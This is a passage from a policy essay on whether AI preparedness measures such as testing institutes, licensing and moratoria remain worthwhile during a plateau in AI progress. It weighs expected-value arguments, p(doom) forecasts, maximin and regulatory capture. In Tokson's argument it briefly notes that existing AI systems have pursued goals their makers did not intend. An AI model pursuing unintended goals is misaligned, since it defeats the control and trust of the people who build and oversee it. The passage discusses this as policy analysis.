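For a measure that costs $100 million a year, a thousandfold return is $100 billion. With $100 trillion at stake, the measure would need a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the catastrophe each year. In the plateau example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, and the measure works in 5% of cases. Even if it removed all of the danger in those cases, its difference-making probability would be only 1 in 4,000 and its return 250-fold. But Winter and Bullock were writing about a period of fast progress, when the danger is presumably higher, and they also expect benefits short of averting a catastrophe.

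A more modest version of their claim is easy to defend. To cover its cost, the measure needs only a one in a million chance per year of preventing a disaster. Even if it has a 95% chance of being useless, it would meet that threshold by removing 0.4% of the danger in the other 5% of cases. A competent testing institute could plausibly do that.

Even this assumes that a failed measure does no harm. If the measure also had a 5% chance of adding as much danger as it might remove, its expected benefit would be zero. Broughel argues, for example, that a ban or pause might raise existential risk by holding back careful developers while rogue states and criminals carried on.

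### Vast benefits at low probability

If a small chance of an enormous harm counts, so does a small chance of an enormous benefit that preparedness might prevent. This is the AI version of the many-gods reply to Pascal. Yudkowsky thought the reply works against the original wager because infinite payoffs are all the same size and cancel out. Finite payoffs need not cancel exactly, and when they are large enough, even the slightest difference in probability determines which choice has the higher expected value.

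*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) defends a version of the many-gods reply for finite payoffs too. The mugger's offer stands out because he has just made it, but some other being who has said nothing might equally give Pascal a vast reward for keeping his wallet. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can discount the tiny chance he happens to have noticed, provided that there are many similar chances on the other side. Thorstad makes a related point with an invented future dictator, Carol, who tortures all living beings. Anyone can make up such a scenario, and replying with a kind dictator settles nothing, so the only way forward is to argue about which scenarios are more plausible.

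The rival possibility has advocates in AI policy. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this view, progress depends heavily on investment momentum, and a pause would probably lead to a long AI winter. Broughel offers golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, as a smaller but real precedent. Some estimates suggest that regulation delayed it by as much as ten years and that many people in poor countries died as a result.

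Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of regulating AI too much "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little, because a society that stopped AI development would be very unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time. If that is right, restriction only delays AI development, while extinction is permanent, but wolajacy's view, if correct, means the delay could become permanent too. Their disagreement is about whether lost progress can be recovered, which no rule about small probabilities can settle.

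How much the symmetry matters depends on the policy. A testing institute could deprive humanity of advanced AI only if its findings led to restrictive rules that were both mistaken and very hard to repeal. A licensing system could do so much more directly, and during a plateau it might block the research that would have restarted progress. Suppose the institute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in 100,000 chance of blocking an equally large benefit. The second possibility reduces its expected value by only a tenth. If a licensing system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of each, the two cancel out and leave only its running costs.

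*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) proposes three checks for anyone tempted to act on a large expected value. They should be confident of a lower limit on the probability, be confident of an upper limit on the impact, and look for other hypotheses whose probability times impact is at least as large. An advocate of preparedness is most likely to skip the third check, since it means taking the possible benefits of AI as seriously as the dangers.

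### Ordinary and astronomical stakes

The less likely a preparedness measure is to make a difference, the larger the stakes must be to justify it. The table shows how large the potential loss would have to be for a $100 million programme to break even.

| Chance of averting the loss | Loss needed to break even | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | Less than 1% of what Covid-19 cost the United States, on the $16 trillion estimate |
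| 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | Less than the cost of Covid-19 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 trillion | About six times the cost of Covid-19 |
| 1 in 1 billion | $100 quadrillion | More than the value of everyone alive, at $7 million a life |

The first three rows don't rely on the distant future, and neither does Shulman and Thornley's estimate, which counts only present benefits to Americans. At $7 million each, the lives of everyone now alive are worth roughly $57 quadrillion. The $100 million programme is therefore worth its cost without counting future generations, unless its chance of averting extinction is below about 1 in 570 million. A critic who calls the argument for it a Pascal's mugging has to believe that the programme is nearly useless or that the danger it guards against is extremely unlikely.

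Other versions of the argument do rely on astronomical stakes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who wants the best for society and would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that seems almost negligible. The share is especially large when the planner cares a lot about the future and AI makes the economy grow fast, because extinction would then destroy immense future wealth. That reasoning may be sound, but it would justify heavy spending long after a plateau had made the danger remote. It also makes the symmetry problem worse, since the same wealth would be lost if restrictions stopped AI permanently.

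Hájek and Jackson also mention an openly Pascalian argument by the philosopher Derek Leben, who holds that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because it might lead to an infinite loss. Infinite stakes don't help a government choose between measures. Hájek showed that in Pascal's wager, tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has the same expected value as believing, because half of infinity is still infinity. Likewise, if preventing an AI disaster had infinite value, a testing institute with a one in a billion chance of preventing it would be worth as much as one with a 50% chance.

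## What if nobody can put a reliable probability on the danger?

All of these calculations need probabilities. In a Pascal's mugging, the probability is too small to act on. Some critics object more basically that nobody knows whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that people who can't keep track of all the considerations may as well make up a number for P(doom), the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster.

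The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this complaint in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts. But a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify the restriction to those people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's guess can't justify it.

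### Why the numbers might be worthless

People usually estimate a risk from similar past cases, known as a reference class. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by a fifth depending on which drivers it picks. Political forecasters have to use cases that are less alike. The psychologist Philip Tetlock suggests comparing a Greek exit from the euro to failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

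A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how rare the large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and politics, and there is no accepted theory of either. Some researchers assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, they couldn't infer from that whether people would lose control of it.

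That leaves the personal judgement of forecasters with good track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are almost no evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. This affects only about one question in a hundred and barely worsens the second forecaster's score on those, so luck hides the difference. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores higher, you would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

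These figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Testing people on rare events is therefore hard but possible. Such a test still wouldn't show that their skill carries over to AI, for the same reason that Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land.

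They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They mention reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That rule is reasonable for a licensing system, but it has much less force against a testing institute, which restricts hardly anyone.

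### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how it brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They tried to persuade each other and could win money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

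The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the two groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. The table compares them with other estimates. In it, "catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Who was asked | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
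| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
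| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% |
| Four leading AI models, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the researchers' figure. Their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions higher individual estimates. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the risk at about 50%, and an OpenAI employee reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

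The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The models' forecasts don't settle the argument, since the models learned from human writing about the same questions. Their estimates for 2050 also vary, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

In the newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated in May and June how the risk depends on the pace of AI progress up to 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. If it is slow, the estimates fall to 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. These experts apparently think a few slow years would postpone much of the danger and reduce the rest, without removing it.

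That is some support for staying prepared, but "slow" in this survey describes AI that has become a capable assistant to human workers, not a plateau. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the slowest scenario in an earlier round came close to human-level AI. The risk after a real plateau could be well below 2%.

Experts and superforecasters agree much more closely about smaller disasters. The same survey asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. A government that doubts every estimate of extinction could still prepare for events like these.

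### What forecasters reply

Forecasters answer that a person who refuses to give a number is still guessing, and that calling a risk "negligible" is an estimate nobody can check. Narayanan and Kapoor make a forecast themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the subject is so uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

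Numerical forecasts also let people track how opinion changes as evidence comes in. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, but doubt that numbers about extinction communicate much. As chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

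Both sides support forecasts of nearer milestones, which people can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five tests related to AI research. Three quarters of those forecasters also saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, but accurate forecasts of test scores don't show that they are right about this risk.

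In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if anyone's estimates deserve trust, it is the superforecasters'. Todd's result weakens the case for preferring their low estimates of the danger, but only somewhat, because people can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

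AI systems might eventually produce better forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how much worse they do on other kinds. These include conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When AI progress plateaus, a government faces the conditional question of how much closing its testing institute would raise the chance of a catastrophe.

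We can't answer that with an overall p(doom), as Thornley's coin example showed. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it's also unclear which precautions people assume when they estimate it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect them, but AI has no obvious "no precautions" case to compare with. Customers want products that follow instructions, so AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway.

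### Policies that suit many possible futures

Narayanan and Kapoor develop their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to choose robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their main goal is resilience, society's ability to limit damage from shocks and recover.

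Many of the measures they favour are capacity measures, including technical expertise in government, research on AI risks, early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licensing and bans on models that anyone can download. They concede that these policies might help contain a superintelligence, but argue that limiting access would also leave the market to a few companies, so that one flawed model could affect many products.

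Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that a measure needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. Testing models before release does fairly well by this standard, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities.

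Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to behave like earlier technologies, while Winter and Bullock think it may soon transform the world, but their lists of useful measures are similar. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. People with very different views of the danger could therefore agree to keep many of the same measures during a plateau.

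The two sides would probably still disagree about how much to spend, because even a measure that helps in every future takes money and staff from other uses. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, that preparedness would avert it in 2% of cases, and that the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. On the 2023 sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, preparedness would be worth about $31 million a year. On the worried group's 20%, it would be worth about $5 billion. CAISI's present budget of $10 million is below both figures, while a $2 billion programme would be justified only on the second. The 2% is also a guess, and a plateau would lower both results. But the example shows why people who disagree about the risk could agree to fund a small institute and still disagree about a large programme.

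### Choosing by the worst outcome

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Tokson points out that policymakers already act on dangers they can't quantify precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate a massive number of existing laws.

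Tokson also thinks AI risk has relevant precedents if one divides it into steps. AI already beats humans at many narrow tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. A forecaster could estimate the probability of each step and multiply them together. But someone still has to judge how closely each precedent resembles the case of advanced AI. As with the four conditions for a successful testing institute, disagreements about each step compound into a much larger disagreement about the overall probability.

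Tokson's main recommendation doesn't require that multiplication. When a new technology creates a nontrivial but unquantified risk of catastrophe, Tokson wants regulators to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is absurd if applied without limits. Nobody would ever board a plane, since the worst outcome of flying is a fatal crash and the worst outcome of staying home is usually milder.

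The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, adapting earlier work by John Rawls, therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin would secure.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic, so that they don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

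A plateau largely meets the condition that no reliable probability is available. Forecasters can improve their estimates of whether progress will resume, but the chance of a catastrophe afterwards would remain very uncertain.

How much decision-makers care about the possible gains from dropping a measure depends on the measure. Closing a testing institute saves little more than its budget, so a government gives up little by keeping it. Ending a licensing system might lead to new medicines or faster economic growth, which most people care about a great deal. Maximin therefore supports capacity measures, such as the institute, much better than restrictive ones, such as licensing.

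The same distinction applies to the condition about unacceptable outcomes. Winding down could leave a government unprepared for a catastrophe, but keeping restrictive measures could also end very badly if they permanently prevented inventions that would have saved many lives. When both options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, maximin provides no clear way to choose between them.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this objection to precaution in general. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas ethics programme, he argues that the precautionary principle overlooks the harm that regulation may do. Winter and Bullock reject the principle's strong form for the same reason. Applied consistently, the principle would rule out both action and inaction. Sunstein suspects that people don't notice this because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than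 they enjoy equal gains. They see the damage a new technology might do more vividly than the benefits they would miss without it. His objection seriously weakens a maximin defence of a moratorium. It weakens the case for a reporting rule less, because a reporting rule prevents few inventions.

The requirement that outcomes be realistic is harder to apply to a plateau. A sudden recovery is easy to imagine if progress has stopped because investors are short of money, but a catastrophe within a few years is much harder to take seriously if researchers have exhausted every known approach. Calling an outcome realistic means judging that it is likely enough to matter, so Gardiner's approach still needs a rough lower limit on the probability, though not an exact figure.

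Strict maximin has a further problem, because preparedness can fail. The worst outcome is a catastrophe whether or not the government keeps its testing institute, so the two options rank equally under the rule. Anyone who argues that keeping the institute is better has to compare the probability of catastrophe with and without it, or at least make some claim about how much damage it would prevent.

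Tokson's argument still depends partly on probability. He relies on a survey in which most AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent, and he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its likely downsides outweighed the harm it prevented. The median in the table's 2023 survey of researchers was 5%, so whether most experts put the chance at 10% or more depends on who is asked and how. Tokson's argument would also weaken if those estimates fell during a long plateau.

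### Which measures need a probability?

Measures that deal with existing models, such as incident reports and Britain's National Agentic Security Unit, can be justified without estimating the danger from future AI if their present benefits cover their cost.

Other measures are worthwhile because they produce information. Suppose a new model might be dangerous, and a $20 billion response would prevent a $100 billion loss if it is. If the chance of danger is 10%, the expected loss from doing nothing is $10 billion, so the government shouldn't respond. A perfectly reliable test would let it respond only when necessary, at an expected cost of $2 billion. The test is therefore worth up to $8 billion.

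A test that costs $100 million would be worth its price at any probability of danger between about 0.13% and 99.5%. Its value is low only when someone is already nearly certain of the answer, so people who disagree widely about the danger can still agree to pay for the test.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value. A test is also worthless if the government would do the same thing whatever the result, and Leicht's account of politics during a plateau suggests that the government might ignore a warning. Epoch AI and METR already publish measurements of progress for free, so a government should pay mainly for what outsiders can't get, such as confidential results from inside companies. In a plateau, the most useful information would be early evidence that progress had resumed. A small team that tests each leading model and reads developers' reports might be enough to provide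 it.

Officials do need a probability to judge measures that are useful mainly in an emergency, such as a reserve corps of experts or heavy spending on security, but a rough one may be enough. If a reserve corps is worth its cost whenever the yearly chance of needing it is above 1 in 1,000, officials only have to decide whether the chance is higher than that.

Restrictive measures need much better evidence, because the burdens they impose are larger and fall on people who may reject the reasons for them. If-then rules partly avoid this problem, because the trigger can be evidence, such as a test showing that a model can help someone make a pathogen. Legislators would still have to decide in advance how dangerous a result must be to justify the restriction. A moratorium has no such trigger, and it would cut off one source of evidence, since nobody can test a model that developers aren't allowed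 to build.

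## Do AI rules become permanent and serve the firms they regulate?

In the worked example, another year of preparedness is not worthwhile if its expected lasting harm exceeds $8 billion. Critics expect some of that harm to come from regulatory capture. Capture could do that much damage only if companies shaped the rules to their own advantage and those rules were hard to remove.

### How capture works

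The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies this theory to AI.

The process starts with compliance costs that don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a yearly safety audit costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend 50%. The large company may dislike the rule but still gain from it, because the rule drives out competitors.

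The companies also hold most of the information regulators need, so officials who don't understand a new technology ask the people who build it. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that capture need not be corrupt. Engineers giving honest advice will probably still recommend the testing method they have spent years on, and a rule that requires it costs their employer almost nothing.

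Dickinson argues that once a rule exists, the companies that gain from it defend it. The argument relies on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a rule earns five companies $200 million each, they all have good reason to hire lobbyists. That $1 billion costs more than 300 million Americans about $3 each, and hardly anyone will write to a legislator over that amount.

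Companies may also have allies who aren't seeking their own gain. Economists call such coalitions "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that benefited from bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. It argues that they teach lawmakers to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, and that industry lobbyists can then shape the details of the rules.

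A plateau could make this worse. When the best models stop improving, rivals catch up, as they did with GPT-4, and the leading companies have more reason to want a barrier to entry. If politicians also lost interest, as Leicht expects, officials would hear mostly from industry.

### Captured rules and rules that merely last

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A bad rule that officials wrote without lobbying is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies lobbied for. Capture is also different from permanence, since a safety rule may last for decades because it works and a captured rule may last only until the next election.

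The expected harm depends on how likely capture is, how much damage it does each year and how long it lasts. Suppose another year of preparedness has a 10% chance of producing a captured rule that costs the public $1 billion a year. If legislators repeal the rule after four years, the expected harm is $400 million. If they take 40 years, the expected harm is $4 billion before discounting, which is half the amount that would change the conclusion of the worked example.

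### What companies have wanted from AI policy so far

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 people in January and February 2024: a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people at American civil society groups, three at European think tanks and one at a British think tank. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that interviewees most often considered important.

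| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding universities and research that suit the industry | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical expertise or fame | 7 |
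| Media capture | Influencing policymakers through the press | 7 |

These counts show what experts worried about, but they are weak evidence of how much influence each channel has. The interviewer also gave them a list of mechanisms to choose from, which may have prompted some answers.

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules, or none at all. Only three talked about companies using policy against their competitors. One of them thought developers had no such aim yet, because they hadn't turned AI into a successful business. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The former congressional staffer said large companies may want their existing practices written into law so that competitors have to spend money to match them. Most interviewees did not believe American AI policy had already been captured.

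The argument about profits is out of date, because some developers now have a business to protect. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing in September to sell shares to the public.

Still, there is a good deal of evidence that industry lobbies for weaker rules. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. The congressional staffer said that trade associations generally opposed any rules for general-purpose AI. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

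Ball agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, but worries more about lobbying from outside the industry. Schools, healthcare providers, banks, lawyers and media companies may see AI as a threat to their income, and a central AI regulator would give them a single place to press for limits. The public could lose as much from this as from capture by the regulated firms.

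In *AI regulation* (2025), the legal scholars and computer scientist Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold offer a reason why capture so often weakens rules. They describe regulation as a game in which each side responds to the other:

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. Companies decide whether to comply or evade the rules.
3. The government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion.
4. Companies that still find the rules too costly can leave the market.

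Governments compete for AI investment, so companies can play them off against each other, and each government has a reason to be lenient. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator in this way and blocked enforcement of the EU's data protection law. The law itself stayed in force, so reading it would not have revealed the capture. Lancieri and colleagues fear that countries will eventually converge on the rules companies prefer, leaving everyone else much worse off.

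Capture of this kind lowers e, the share of the loss that preparedness averts, because a testing institute that goes easy on companies prevents fewer disasters. It hardly adds to K, the lasting harm that preparedness does. The lower e is still an argument against paying for the institute. But the remedy might be to make the institute more independent, and closing it would rule that out.

### David Sacks's charge against Dario Amodei

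In American politics, people usually use "capture" in Stigler's sense. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks repeated the charge after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law on 30 November 2026.

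Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. He also wants to limit how fast companies can use new models to build still better ones, with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Under his plan, the government could block a model's release or stop a company from training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this "close to a license to train". Most of the plan's measures are therefore restrictive.

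Sacks objects that these are fixed costs which large laboratories can absorb, "especially when their product is a single model family". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He also objects to who would be covered. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports him as saying that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use.

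In June, Amodei set out much of his case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He used to favour only transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and detailed rules would probably have missed them. He thinks the evidence has since changed, and cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity. He expects biological risks to follow. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly in them. He says companies can't simply agree to be careful, because only a law can make all of them comply.

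Some details of the plan are hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge. A company that wanted protection would presumably ask for immunity from lawsuits and a single weak federal standard. Amodei rejects both in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the law, and states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. OpenAI's proposed framework seems to fit the theory better. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the framework covers overriding other rules in far more detail than how models would be tested or who would test them.

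Other critics have accused Anthropic of wanting rules that are too weak. In October, Politico obtained the company's confidential draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised changes, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

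The motives of those arguing don't settle whether AI rules serve the firms they regulate. Anthropic would benefit from some rules, but venture capitalists benefit from having fewer, and Wei and colleagues warn that companies often make self-serving accusations of capture. Sacks's point about fixed costs holds regardless of motive, and how much it matters depends on which firms the law covers.

The line between large and small developers is difficult to draw. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. As Winter and Bullock point out, that cutoff would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning system. A cutoff based on computing power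 has the opposite fault, because computing gets cheaper and more small developers cross the line each year. During a plateau, they would cross it with models no more capable than those already tested, so the burden would grow without making anyone safer.

Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition. That would help, but it would also make the definition easier for companies to influence, since fewer people watch an agency revise a definition than watch a legislature pass a bill.

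Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability needs no standing regulator, which is an advantage during a plateau because there is little to maintain and little for companies to capture. But courts mostly act after the harm, and a company can't fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe if the damages exceed its assets. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

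### Can governments undo AI rules?

Winter and Bullock concede that regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, though its members proposed more than 150 bills on AI alone over the two years to the start of 2025. Agencies can change their own regulations without Congress, but Dickinson argues that the procedures for doing so have become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid them. Old rules then stay in place while officials govern through informal guidance.

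Even captured rules can be repealed, as US airline regulation was. From 1938, a federal board decided which routes each airline could fly and what fares it could charge, which protected established airlines from new competitors. Most of the large airlines opposed reform, as Olson would have predicted, but Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The rules had lasted about 40 years, which is the worse case in the calculation above. Congress kept the separate system of safety regulation, so it could remove the economic restrictions without making flying more dangerous.

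The EU's AI Act is a more recent test. It came into force in August 2024, with most duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, due to apply two years later. In November 2025, before those duties had started, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Legislators can evidently reopen even a large AI law quickly. But the Commission proposed a delay rather than a repeal, and postponing duties that nobody yet depends on is easier than abolishing a system that companies have paid to join.

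Officials can update many of the Act's annexes and procedures, but Winter and Bullock note that its core definitions are fixed. For example, the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

Because passing laws is hard, a Congress that can't repeal a bad rule probably can't restore a good one either, so whatever happens by default tends to continue. A regulation written into law stays in force by default, but an agency that depends on yearly funding shrinks or closes unless legislators act. A president can cancel an executive order without Congress, as happened with the 2023 order on AI. The critics' worry about permanence therefore applies mainly to statutes, and much less to a testing institute that needs new funding every year.

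Legislators can give a law an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in force by default. This guards against lasting capture by the regulated firms, but during a plateau in AI progress, a reporting law might expire just when nobody in Congress is interested in renewing it.

### Deregulation can be permanent too

In 2025, Republicans in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

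Winter and Bullock opposed the moratorium, mainly because it would have been hard to reverse. They argue that once Congress had passed it, Congress would have been unlikely to repeal it or replace it with a substantial federal law. States would have lost the power to act while the federal government still wasn't using its own power. They say that such a moratorium has no precedent for an emerging technology. In the past, Congress decided how to regulate the technology before overriding the state laws that conflicted with its decision.

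The airline law followed that order. It ended federal control of fares and routes, and it barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. The ban on state regulation is still in force.

A ten-year ban passed during a plateau would be a premature wind-down that would be hard to correct. If progress resumed in the third year, states would have to wait seven more years or persuade Congress to repeal the ban. In the test, this lowers s, the share of the benefit that a government can recover by rebuilding later. People who trust that preparedness can be rebuilt therefore have their own reason to oppose such bans.

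Parekh recounts that after the vote, the president signed an order to curtail state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House proposed a single national framework, and Sacks said Congress could pass bipartisan legislation within months, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). A national framework could avoid the moratorium's fault by replacing state reporting laws with a federal one, so that companies face fewer conflicting rules and the government still gets its reports.

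### Could governments misuse the powers?

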